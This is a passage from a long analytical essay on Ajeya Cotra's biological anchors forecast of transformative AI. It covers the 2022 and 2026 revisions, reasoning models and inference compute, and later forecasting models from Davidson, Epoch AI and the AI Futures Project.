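How much Yudkowsky's objections matter depends on how one reads Cotra's median date of about 2050. Some people read it as the year when somebody can afford the computation to train a transformative model. Others read it as an upper bound, a year by which transformative AI has probably arrived, perhaps long before. Still others read it as a central estimate of when transformative AI arrives.

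The calculation itself gives only the year when enough computation becomes affordable. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Cotra wrote that the model "is not directly estimating the probability of transformative AI", only the chance that some project could get enough computation. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* and Hadshar describe the output the same way. Treating that year as an upper bound or a central estimate for the arrival of transformative AI requires further assumptions.

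| Premise | Year of affordability | Upper bound | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimated requirement isn't too low | needed | needed | needed |
| The estimated requirement isn't too high | needed | not needed | needed |
| Data and training environments are ready | not needed | needed | needed |
| Engineers can get the run to work and finish it | not needed | needed | needed |
| People use the model widely enough to change the economy | not needed | needed | needed |
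| Nobody finds a cheaper route first | not needed | not needed | needed, unless delays offset it |

An overestimate of the compute needed to train transformative AI is wrong as a central estimate but still valid as an upper bound, because that much compute would be enough.

### What has to be ready besides the chips

Cotra thought the model overstated the chance of transformative AI for years as early as 2025, because a developer with enough chips might still lack datasets, robustness testing or regulatory approval. She thought it understated the chance for years as late as 2075, because researchers might have found other ways to build it by then.

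Readers argued about training data in the comments on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. One thought developers had been lucky with language models, because a huge amount of text already existed for the models to predict, and nobody knew what the equivalent would be for harder tasks. Another replied that companies can buy data. A company that spends $10 billion on a training run could, for a tenth as much, pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year each for five years to build training environments. The first reader answered that this works for translations or labelled videos, but that hard tasks are different because it's unclear what the data should contain.

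Evidence since then partly supports both views. Developers have trained models to do software tasks that take people more than a day, so they found suitable training material for those tasks. But METR found that models do worse where a computer can't check the answer, which fits the sceptical reader's worry.

Cotra's model also leaves out how long a training run takes, and she thought that including it might stretch the late end of the forecast. Filan pointed out to her that 10³⁰ FLOP on a computer doing 10²⁰ FLOP/s would take about 300 years. She answered that more chips can usually shorten a run, because a model can often learn from 100 million examples by processing 100,000 at once in only 1,000 successive steps. She was less sure that this would work for evolution and the longest horizons. Suppose each example lasts one subjective year and the model works through it 1,000 times faster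 than a person would. One step then takes almost nine hours, so 1,000 steps take a year and 10,000 take ten years, however many chips the developer owns.

### Karnofsky's case for a loose bound

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but still found the model useful. He thought developers would almost certainly not build transformative AI the way the model describes. He expected specialised systems to earn money first, which would attract funding and produce more data about how people work with AI. These systems would gradually become broader until some combination of them could automate enough research to transform the world, without a single giant training run. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra also thought this spread-out transition might be more likely than the single run.

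Karnofsky contrasted the model with climate models, which try to include every major factor that could push the temperature up or down. Cotra's model leaves out factors that everybody can already identify and that will almost certainly matter. He therefore used it to decide which probabilities a reasonable person could hold:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
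|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

His reason for the 2060 figure is that, in the model, developers can afford even very large training runs by then and will be "swimming in compute". They will also have had 40 years to deal with everything else, about as long as the time between the Apple IIe and his essay. By 2100 they could afford to repeat all the computation of animal evolution, and they would have had more time to work on the remaining problems than had passed between the first programmable computers and his essay.

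He thought transformative AI could plausibly arrive by 2036, but only if several uncertain things went right. Training over long horizons might be unaffordable, 15 years might be too short to assemble the data, and he saw no particular reason to expect a new paradigm in that time. He also thought the model slightly understated the chance, because profitable AI could attract investment that speeds up progress and makes AI more profitable.

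These ranges are wide, but they are narrow enough for Karnofsky to decide how seriously to take the idea that this could be the most important century in history. That idea deserves to be taken seriously whether the chance of transformative AI by 2100 is one in three or 90%. He was mainly addressing people who assumed that nothing like transformative AI was close. He wrote in his reply to Yudkowsky that the model gives people who expect AI sooner on other grounds no reason to change their minds.

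### When an upper bound becomes a best guess

Yudkowsky objected to treating an estimate that is predictably too high as the middle of a range. In his dialogue, an imaginary internet user adds up the computation evolution used, and another character keeps the total as the median because it is as likely to be too low as too high. Yudkowsky argued that anyone could have seen it was too high, even without knowing which better method would come along, because knowledge "is a ratchet that usually only turns one way". He thought the same reasoning applied to Cotra's estimate.

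This is a good argument against reading her median as a central estimate, and some simple arithmetic shows how much it could matter. Cotra's model gives a 50% chance that enough computation is affordable by 2052. Suppose there is also an independent 30% chance (a made-up figure) that somebody finds a cheaper route by then. If nothing delays either route, the chance of transformative AI by 2052 is

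1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.3) = 65%

To bring that back to 50%, delays would have to lower the chance on Cotra's own route to about 29%. A straight line between her 8% for 2030 and 47% for 2050 reaches 29% in about 2041. So the delay between being able to afford the computation and having a working transformative model would need to be about 11 years. That's possible if training environments are very hard to build, but a long time for a company that could already pay for the chips.

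Cotra wrote that if her route was possible and she had correctly estimated how much computation it required, the model's probabilities "should be underestimates". Some of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors remained fairly confident that they were underestimates. She still treated the median as a rough central estimate because she thought other distortions made the probabilities too high, and because she believed that anyone making a surprising forecast bears some burden of proof.

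Karnofsky made a similar adjustment. He would normally take "mildly surprised if it didn't happen" to mean a probability of 60% to 65%, but he cut this to 50% by 2060. The year by which the probability reaches 50% is the median, so his argument for a bound also ended in a central estimate. The burden of proof is a reason for caution about what to believe, but neither he nor Cotra derived the size of their adjustments from anything.

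It may instead be more cautious to plan for an earlier date. A commenter on Karnofsky's reply argued that when people decide what to do, the burden should fall on those who want to wait, since preparing too early usually does less harm than preparing too late. Karnofsky agreed and said he often acted as though transformative AI were 10 to 15 years away, although his median estimate was 40 years.

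### The unassigned 10%

The upper bound is only as reliable as the claim that some affordable training run would produce transformative AI. Cotra assigned a 10% probability to none of her anchors being enough, so the model gives no year by which transformative AI is certain to arrive.

The 10% probability that none of the anchors is enough affects late dates much more than the median. Assuming that one of them is enough raises the probability of transformative AI by 2100 from 78% to about 87% (78 ÷ 90), but makes the median only about three years earlier, at 2049. So someone who doubts that enough computation must eventually work can accept most of the model's mid-century forecast and still reject it as an upper bound.

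Cotra defined the 10% on the assumption that data and environments are available, and wrote that a fully precise forecast would lower the probabilities further to account for the chance that they are not. This conflicts with one commenter's suggestion that about half of the 10% already covers the possibility that data is a severe bottleneck.

### Transformative by which test?

Authors also differ on what event they are forecasting. Cotra's test requires economic growth of about 32% a year instead of about 2.8%. She told Filan that a transformative model released into the world of 2021 would double the economy within a couple of years.

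Karnofsky's test for transformative AI, in his lay summary of the model, is whether AI can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. The test does not measure economic growth, and AI could pass it while laboratories, factories and regulators still hold growth back. In her 2022 update, Cotra lowered the threshold further. She thought automating most of the work of machine learning research would be enough, because faster AI research would soon make it possible to automate the rest.

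The three tests could be met years apart, but the training requirement in the 2020 model barely depends on which one is used. Epoch AI suspects that Cotra would have used the same anchors with a somewhat different definition of transformative AI. The anchors describe a machine that can do roughly what a human brain can do. The model doesn't address whether automating AI research requires such a machine, or whether having one would make the economy grow ten times faster.

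Hobbhahn, who reran the model with different inputs, came to treat artificial general intelligence and transformative AI as separate events. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn gave a median of 2030 or earlier for artificial general intelligence but was "mostly confused" about transformative AI, because it was unclear how powerful AI would affect the economy. Hobbhahn also expected AI to become dangerous 5 to 15 years before it transformed the economy, so a forecast of when that transformation will happen could be a poor guide to when safety work has to be ready.

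### Late 2026

By late 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that had been open for decades and doing much of the coding at the leading laboratories. Yet the world economy was growing at far less than 32% a year.

Transformative AI hasn't arrived according to Cotra's growth test. This is consistent with the model, which gave it only about an 8% chance of arriving by 2030. It looks much closer by her later test, because AI does a growing share of machine learning research. But METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, so AI can't yet do most of that work well.

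These abilities took far less computation than a reader of the 2020 report would have expected. Even after six years of algorithmic progress at the slow end of Cotra's assumed rate, the short-horizon median is still about 2,500 times the computation of the largest known run. If algorithms improved threefold a year, it is about 14 times as much. If AI does automate machine learning research soon, her anchors will have given amounts that were more than enough, so they will have held as upper bounds, but her central estimate will have been too high.

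Growth hasn't followed ability, possibly because companies need years to reorganise around a new tool. Alternatively, the models may still lack an ability that most jobs require, such as judging work that has no clear right answer, or the tasks AI can't do may limit the value of the tasks it can do. Growth figures alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, and each could imply a very different date for tenfold growth.

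Cotra had expected some of this. She guessed in her report that models trained only on short tasks could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable work people do, including customer service and some coding. She added that employment would fall by much less than the share of work automated, since new technology also creates work. Machines have taken over most of the work people did in 1500, mainly farming, with little lasting effect on employment. If workers receive about 60% of national income, doing 5% of their work for free would directly raise output by roughly 3%, a one-time gain equal to about a year of ordinary growth.

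Karnofsky's ranges for 2060 and 2100 look safe, but largely because they are so wide. His range for 2036, which set an upper limit on the probability instead of a lower one, looks much weaker. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance above 50%, but Astral Codex Ten describes a 2026 discussion in which forecasts run from the late 2020s to the 2040s, though most of them are for human-level AI. Someone who uses the growth test can expect human-level AI by 2030 and still doubt that the economy will be growing by 32% a year in 2036.

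## Do reasoning models undermine a forecast built on training compute?

Cotra's 2020 forecast uses training compute as its only measure of what an AI system can do. Since late 2024, developers have also been able to get better answers by letting a trained model think for longer. This uses more compute each time the model runs, and the forecast has no term for that compute.

### How a reasoning model works

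To make a reasoning model, developers start with a language model that has learned to predict the next word. They train it by reinforcement learning on hard problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. Before each answer, the model writes a long series of steps, called a chain of thought. Training reinforces the chains that end in a correct answer, and over many problems the model gets better at splitting up a task, spotting its own mistakes and trying another approach. Once it can make good use of long chains, it can put more inference compute into harder problems.

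OpenAI announced the first of these models, o1, in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1. Epoch fitted a curve linking compute to test scores for OpenAI's non-reasoning models, then read off the compute that corresponded to o1's score. On a set of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Estimates for other tests and models centred on ten times, with a range of 1 to 100. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the compute.

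Cotra's model could count the gain from reasoning as algorithmic progress if all of it came from training. But Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on and off, and found that the training and the extra thinking contributed about equally, or roughly threefold each if the total gain is tenfold. The extra thinking made the model's output 10 to 20 times longer. Reasoning brought no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch looked at, and it helped little with creative writing or with guessing where a photo was taken.

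### Cotra's composed steps

Cotra described something similar in 2020 as one of the ways researchers might shorten the effective horizon length. People usually make long-term decisions by reasoning in words, and can explain them as a series of short steps. Someone might sell a company because the offer was good, and think the offer was good because the company had few ways to find new customers. Cotra suggested training a model on short steps like these and chaining many of them together to reach a decision. Developers would then train the model to produce the final decision directly, without working through the steps.

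DeepMind had already done this with the board game Go, as Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) explains. AlphaGo Zero started with a network that suggested moves for a given position. Two copies played 25,000 games against each other, each calling the network thousands of times to search many moves ahead. The search made them much stronger than the network alone. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, and repeated the process with the improved network.

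In Cotra's formula, this replaces the length of the whole task with the length of one step. Suppose a decision takes 8.8 hours of thought, the middle of her medium-horizon band, and people can train the model on one-minute steps. The horizon then falls by a factor of about 530, and the training requirement falls from 3 × 10³⁴ to about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Today's methods do only part of this. Models do chain short steps together, but the reward usually comes at the end and covers the whole chain. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, about a coding model released in 2026, explains that one attempt at a task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a good or bad result gives little information about which decision caused it. At five tokens per subjective second, 100,000 tokens is about five and a half hours of experience. If the model makes one mistake in hundreds of steps and still finishes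 the task, the final reward hardly changes.

Cursor inserted a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and recorded how the hint changed the model's next action. It then trained the model to act that way without the hint. This is close to what Cotra had in mind, because the model learns from a single step, but Cursor used it alongside the reward for the whole task.

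Evidence from DeepSeek suggests that ordinary pre-training has done more to keep the horizon short. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, DeepSeek's R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning. If a reasoning chain averaged 10,000 tokens, which was Epoch's guess for a smaller model, R1 practised on about 200 million chains, each equivalent to about half an hour of experience. If every training example had to be that long, Cotra's formula would require roughly 10²⁸ FLOP for a network the size of DeepSeekMath-V2. DeepSeek used less than 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training and reinforcement learning together. As with METR's 27-hour tasks, most of the ability must have come from feedback over shorter horizons, in this case from predicting text.

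### How much compute goes into reinforcement learning

Developers publish little about this, and the figures that exist vary enormously:

| Model | Reinforcement learning compute | Compared with pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 10²⁰ FLOP | under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | about 10²³ FLOP | under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10²³ FLOP | about 20% |
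| Grok 4 (xAI) | not published | about equal |

The first two entries are poor guides to what it takes to advance the frontier, because Microsoft and Nvidia had also trained their models on chains of thought written by stronger reasoning models. The Grok 4 entry comes from a chart that xAI showed at the launch in July 2025. Reinforcement learning can now use more compute than training the base model did. Cursor puts 85% of Composer 2.5's compute into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, nearly six times the compute used for the base model.

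In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord argued in November 2025 that reinforcement learning would soon give poor returns on compute. On a mathematics competition test, 100 times more inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, but 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. On a logarithmic scale the second slope is about half the first, so matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The training curve for OpenAI's next model, o3, had about the same slope as o1's.

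Early gains from reinforcement learning took little extra compute because developers started from so little. If a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises it from 1% of the pre-training compute to 10%, total training compute goes up by only 9%. Once the two use equal compute, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. By Ord's rates, that tenfold increase improves a model as much as 3 times more inference would, which is equivalent to only about 2.2 times more pre-training. So 10²⁷ FLOP split between the two kinds of training isn't equivalent to 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training, and a model like Cotra's shouldn't simply add them.

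Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepted much of this but argued that the data were too thin to rely on the figure of 10,000. That figure depends on slopes read off a few points in one company's charts. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small expense, and one later study found an algorithm with more than twice the slope of an older one, though at much smaller scales. Ord expected perhaps another jump or two before cheap scaling ended. A year later, METR's time horizons were still growing at about the same fast rate, which could reflect those last jumps, better algorithms, or both.

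It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. If it only draws out what the base model could already do, then pre-training compute still sets the limit, and Cotra's reliance on a single quantity is more defensible than it seems. *Slowdown After 2028* describes an experiment that gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a success if any attempt was right. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with a few attempts, but the base models overtook them somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. The experiment used short problems and little reinforcement learning. For longer work, Epoch AI holds that reinforcement learning has enabled models to do many of METR's tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute.

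### Trading inference for training

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, measured how much extra inference compute makes up for less training compute, to see whether legal limits on training compute would still work. To get 70% on the same PhD-level science questions, the best models in one band of training compute needed about 111,000 inference tokens, while models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. The article reports that 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute make up for one order of magnitude less training compute, but its token counts differ by a factor of 14, which is only about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures fall within an older Epoch AI estimate of 1 to 2. Token counts also somewhat overstate the extra computation needed, because a model with less training compute is usually smaller and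 uses less computation per token.

Using more tokens to answer a question can make up for less training compute only within limits. In every half-year that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped improving beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training compute did better at any given number. OpenAI released two open models on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model scored higher at every setting. It also gained about five times as much from each extra token on a test of scientific programming, though the smaller model gained more on some easier tests.

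Letting models think longer also changes how developers should train them. *Chinchilla*'s ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a training budget, ignoring the compute needed to run it. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) optimizes the model's size, its training data and the number of attempts at each answer together, and finds that it is best to train a smaller model on more data than the Chinchilla ratio suggests. Developers seem to be moving that way, since Ruiloba Portilla found that models were shrinking by about half every 15 months relative to their Chinchilla-optimal size. As with the original Chinchilla result, Cotra's method would turn this saving into a higher estimate.

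### A tenfold increase, converted

Ord's essay for Forethought gives a rule of thumb that is easy to apply to Cotra's model:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Ten times more inference compute is one order of magnitude, so it is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of training, or a factor of

10^0.7 ≈ 5

A model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP that thinks for ten times as long should therefore perform about as well as one trained with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Ruiloba Portilla's stated rate also gives a factor of about 5, because 1 ÷ 1.4 is about 0.7 and 10^0.7 is about 5. The token counts imply a factor of about 7, and the older Epoch range implies 3 to 10.

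In the worked example for the medium-horizon anchor, a tenfold increase in inference lowers the training requirement from 3 × 10³⁴ to 6 × 10³³ FLOP, and the run becomes affordable in about 2043 instead of 2046. A hundredfold increase would cut the requirement by a factor of 25 and bring the date forward to about 2041. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, as in Crox's scorecard, the tenfold increase brings the date forward by only about eight months.

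### Is the change too small to matter?

These results mostly support Scott Alexander, who wrote on Astral Codex Ten that longer thinking was probably too small a change to show up on the scale of Cotra's model. Her model covers a gap of about twelve orders of magnitude in training compute. The first reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to about one order of magnitude, while her three neural network anchors differ by seven.

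But a one-time tenfold gain doesn't explain the faster growth that followed. According to *METR Time Horizons*, task time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since. Training compute didn't speed up to match. If threefold growth in the horizon corresponded to Crox's 10.7-fold growth in effective compute, then at the same ratio tenfold growth would take about 140-fold growth in effective compute. That would mean developers have been gaining roughly an extra order of magnitude of effective compute every year. The conversion is crude because nobody has shown that horizons and effective compute keep a fixed ratio, and METR also changed some of its tasks. AI's own contribution to research may account for some of the faster growth.

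In 2025 it was reasonable to see the faster pace as a single jump. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. It said the release of o3 alone could explain the last figure, and forecast a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years. METR's estimate in November 2026 was 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Two years of faster growth are enough to affect a forecast whose median was three decades away, and Alexander's argument doesn't address them.

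### Should the forecast count the cost of running the model?

Cotra's inequality is about whether somebody can pay for the training run. If a model needs a lot of inference to match a person, somebody must also pay for it on every task. Ord points out in his Forethought essay that using 100 times more inference per task cuts the number of copies that the same chips can run to 1% of what it was. It could also make the first human-level systems more expensive than the people they would replace. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* lists the same two effects.

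Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* treats training and running a model as parts of one compute budget. In its example, a developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model and another 10²⁶ to run it. An additional 10²⁶ FLOP doubles the output whether the developer runs twice as many copies or trains a better model. Cotra defines transformative AI in terms of economic output, so the combined budget is arguably the right quantity to forecast.

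With Cotra's 2020 inputs, the cost of running the model is too small to change the forecast date. When the medium-horizon training run becomes affordable in 2046, a dollar buys about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, an hour of the model's work costs about 26 cents. If the model thinks 100 times as long to do the same work, the cost rises to $26, which is still comparable to an hourly wage. The training run uses about 7 × 10³¹ FLOP, enough to run 220 million copies for a year, or 2.2 million if each thinks 100 times as long.

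If transformative AI comes early, running costs could matter much more. If algorithms improve threefold a year without limit, the training run becomes affordable in 2032 and takes only about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. By Cotra's estimate of the compute needed to run a model, the same amount of compute would run 130,000 copies for a year, or 1,300 if each copy used 100 times more compute for thinking. That many extra workers wouldn't make the world economy grow ten times faster.

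However, Cotra's figure for running a model assumed 2020 algorithms, and algorithms that reduce the compute needed for training should also reduce the compute needed to run a model. DeepSeekMath-V2 uses about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. At that rate, the 2032 run would be equivalent to about 32 million copies for a year, even with 100 times more thinking. The cost of reaching a given capability also falls quickly after a model's release. On one set of hard mathematics problems, reaching a score of about 27% took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed capability generally falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 a year. At that pace, a hundredfold increase in cost from long thinking would be offset in two to three years, although Epoch warns that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the smaller, cheaper models.

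## How was the forecast revised, and what did it influence?

Two years after finishing the report, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. Other forecasters have since kept parts of her model and replaced the rest. People still argue over whether it led Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of AI safety work, to expect transformative AI too late.

### The 2022 update

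| Transformative AI | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | about 8% | about 15% |
| By 2036 | about 15% | about 35% |
| By 2050 | about 50% | about 60% |
| Median | about 2050 | about 2040 |

Cotra translated the change in her forecast for 2036 into a likelihood ratio. Her odds of transformative AI arriving by then rose from 0.15/0.85 to 0.35/0.65, a factor of about three. This meant she was treating everything she had seen and thought about since 2020 as about three times more likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2036 than in one where it doesn't.

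Her main reason was that she had lowered the threshold, which AI could now meet by automating most of machine learning research. If people alone would need ten years to work out how to train an AI scientist, AI that made the field ten times faster would cut that to about one year.

An AI that does machine learning research should also be easier to train than one that does science in general. Developers can train it on all public code, their own private code and recordings of what their engineers type. Most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and failed experiments that led to it.

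This weakened her best argument for long horizons, that a transformative model must learn new skills as efficiently as a person. By 2022 she still hadn't seen anyone train a model to do this cheaply. Some people cited EfficientZero as a counterexample, since it learned video games from about two hours of play per game. She replied that it spent those hours learning facts such as which way the paddle moves, which a person works out in under a minute. She now thought the first transformative models wouldn't need this kind of learning.

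She therefore gave substantial weight to a new anchor, a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. Its horizon is about one subjective second, compared with 32 seconds for the middle of her short-horizon anchor, so the formula for training compute gives a requirement 32 times smaller. The Chinchilla result, which she listed as a reason for later dates, raises the requirement about ninefold, offsetting part of that reduction.

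Her other reasons for earlier dates included the tenfold correction to her estimate of how much computation a dollar buys, which makes the medium-horizon run affordable about four years sooner. She also expected profitable AI to attract more research, and AI to do some of that research. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, and progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted.

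Besides Chinchilla, Cotra's evidence for later dates included her surprise that companies had built so few useful products on language models. She had in mind assistants that write emails and do simple shopping, or coding tools that excited people more than OpenAI's Codex did. One reader suggested that large companies were holding back for fear of a scandal. Cotra considered the reasons for earlier dates much stronger overall, but she gave only about a 15% chance that training a transformative model would cost less than $10 billion.

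Readers questioned why the new forecast adds 3 to 4 percentage points of probability a year between 2030 and 2040, then only one point a year until 2050. Cotra answered that spending on training was rising fast from a low base and couldn't keep rising that fast for long. By the 2040s developers would be spending tens of billions of dollars on a run, and each further year would add less. That fits her model, in which growth slows once budgets reach their cap, but a reader pointed out that she would have to be very sure the slowdown comes right around 2040.

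Another reader thought it odd that Cotra gave about 10% to the years before 2026 and only 5% to the four years after. She agreed that the 10% looked a bit high. With 2026 nearly over, the threshold worth checking is her lower one, AI that speeds up AI progress "manyfold". METR's investigation of Anthropic found a twofold speedup.

### November 2026

Cotra's latest argument starts from that investigation and doesn't use the anchors. Anthropic had told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Cotra judged from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. She called METR's report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years.

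She then argued that the acceleration could compound, because better models would speed up the researchers who build the next ones. If it does, naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. She wrote that this was much sooner than most outside researchers' projections, including *AI 2027*.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how an extrapolation can give such an early date, and how sensitive that date is to the assumptions. Suppose Anthropic now makes in six months the progress that used to take a year. If each further year's worth takes half as long as the one before, then any amount of progress fits into the next six months (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + …). If each takes 90% as long, the same sum comes to 54 months. One doubling at one company isn't enough evidence to tell these cases apart. Cotra's own argument includes two of the forces that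 would slow the process: researchers need chips for experiments, and good ideas get harder to find.

### Letting AI speed up its own development

In the 2020 model, chip prices and algorithms improve at a fixed rate regardless of what AI can do. Tom Davidson, then also at Open Philanthropy, changed this in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In Davidson's model, chips and algorithms improve faster when more research goes into them, and AI systems do a growing share of that research long before they can do all of it. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

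The date moved earlier even though Davidson assumed a high compute requirement for full automation, about 10³⁶ FLOP. That is roughly 30 times Cotra's medium-horizon median and would have added several years at her fixed rates.

Davidson's 2043 and Cotra's 2040 estimates are not independent. Scott Alexander remarked that Cotra moved to 2040 partly because Davidson's work had convinced her (quoted in *Ajeya Cotra*, an archive of his passages about her).

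Forecasters disagree about how much this missing feedback explains. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), a researcher who generally defends Cotra's approach wrote that Cotra's dates were too late mainly because she left out the acceleration that AI causes before it becomes transformative. Alexander instead blames her low estimate of algorithmic progress. He is probably right for the years up to 2025, because algorithms improved much faster than she had assumed even while AI did hardly any of the research. In February 2026 Alexander still thought self-improvement had barely begun to have effects. If METR is right about Anthropic, the feedback matters much more from 2026 onwards.

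### Replacing the brain with scaling laws

Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) derives a compute requirement from how long a model could write before a judge could tell its text from a person's, rather than from biology.

Language models learn by predicting human text, and a scaling law predicts how far they will fall short of perfect prediction. Call the shortfall *D*, measured in nats (units of information) per token. An ideal judge gains about *D* nats of evidence from each token, so to reach given odds that a machine wrote the text, the judge needs about

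tokens = ln(odds) / *D*

If *D* is 0.01, the judge needs about 460 tokens to reach odds of 100 to 1, because ln(100) is about 4.6. People are worse judges than this, so the model could pass as human for longer. A model that could pass as human for the length of a scientific paper could presumably write the paper. The compute needed to train it is then an upper bound, since a model might do useful research without imitating people perfectly.

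This approach avoids having to estimate the brain's FLOP/s, the parameter count and the effective horizon length. But someone still has to choose how long the model must pass as human, and the result depends on that choice about as much as Cotra's does on the horizon length. Under the Chinchilla law, *D* is roughly inversely proportional to the sixth root of training compute, so passing as human for ten times as long takes about a million times more compute. The approach also extrapolates the scaling law far beyond the sizes anyone has tested.

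Epoch AI used Cotra's numbers in GATE (2025), a model of how AI automation and investment would affect economic growth. GATE's central requirement of 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP comes from her report, with a range from 10³³ to 10⁴¹. The central value is about a hundred times her medium-horizon median, and the top of the range is her evolution anchor.

GATE's choice matters less now than it would have in 2020. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year since then, GPT-6 Astra's training run is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, developers would reach Cotra's medium-horizon median in about four and a half years and GATE's central value in about six and a half.

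### Setting the requirement from what AI can already do

The AI Futures Project's model still measures progress in effective compute but does not use estimates based on the brain. It forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI capable enough that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project originally used METR's task time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) give two reasons for wanting a better method. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upwards, which greatly affects the forecast date.

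They added two other ways to set the requirement, company revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. They prefer uplift, and they describe a simple version of the calculation that assumes uplift minus one grows exponentially. With Kokotajlo's median inputs, uplift is 2 today and doubles (after subtracting one) every five months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The time to get there is

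5 months × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

The weakest input is today's uplift. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at 4 on average, but they have obvious reasons to overestimate it. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and starting from 4 moves it to about September 2027. These dates are less than two years apart because the growth is so fast. The doubling time matters about as much as the starting uplift, and much of the evidence for it comes from the same kind of employee survey.

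All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and fed them into the same model. Their own medians still differ by over two years:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
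| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates are for automated coding, which could come well before a tenfold increase in economic growth. They also assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible. Cotra made a similar assumption in 2020, when she excluded events that might halt AI research. One reader of her 2022 update objected that if regulation delays AI by 20 years, every forecast made this way will have left out one of the most important factors.

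Kokotajlo sees his recent models as building on Cotra's. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, he recalled changing each input in her spreadsheet to what he thought was right and getting a median of about 2030. Karnofsky had contrasted her framework with climate models, but Kokotajlo once compared it to them and argued that everybody's forecast should be a variation on it. Another commenter thought Kokotajlo was giving her too much credit and that his recent models obviously don't build on hers.

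The inputs now have little in common, but Kokotajlo kept the structure, in which effective compute grows along a measurable trend until it reaches a threshold.

### From a training cost to a measure of ability

Alexander credits Cotra with introducing the idea of time horizons, which METR made famous. METR's 2025 paper on them cites her report, but its task time horizon is a different quantity from her effective horizon length. The task time horizon is also far easier to measure, which is probably why the AI Futures Project used it instead of the anchors to set a compute requirement.

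### Karnofsky and Open Philanthropy

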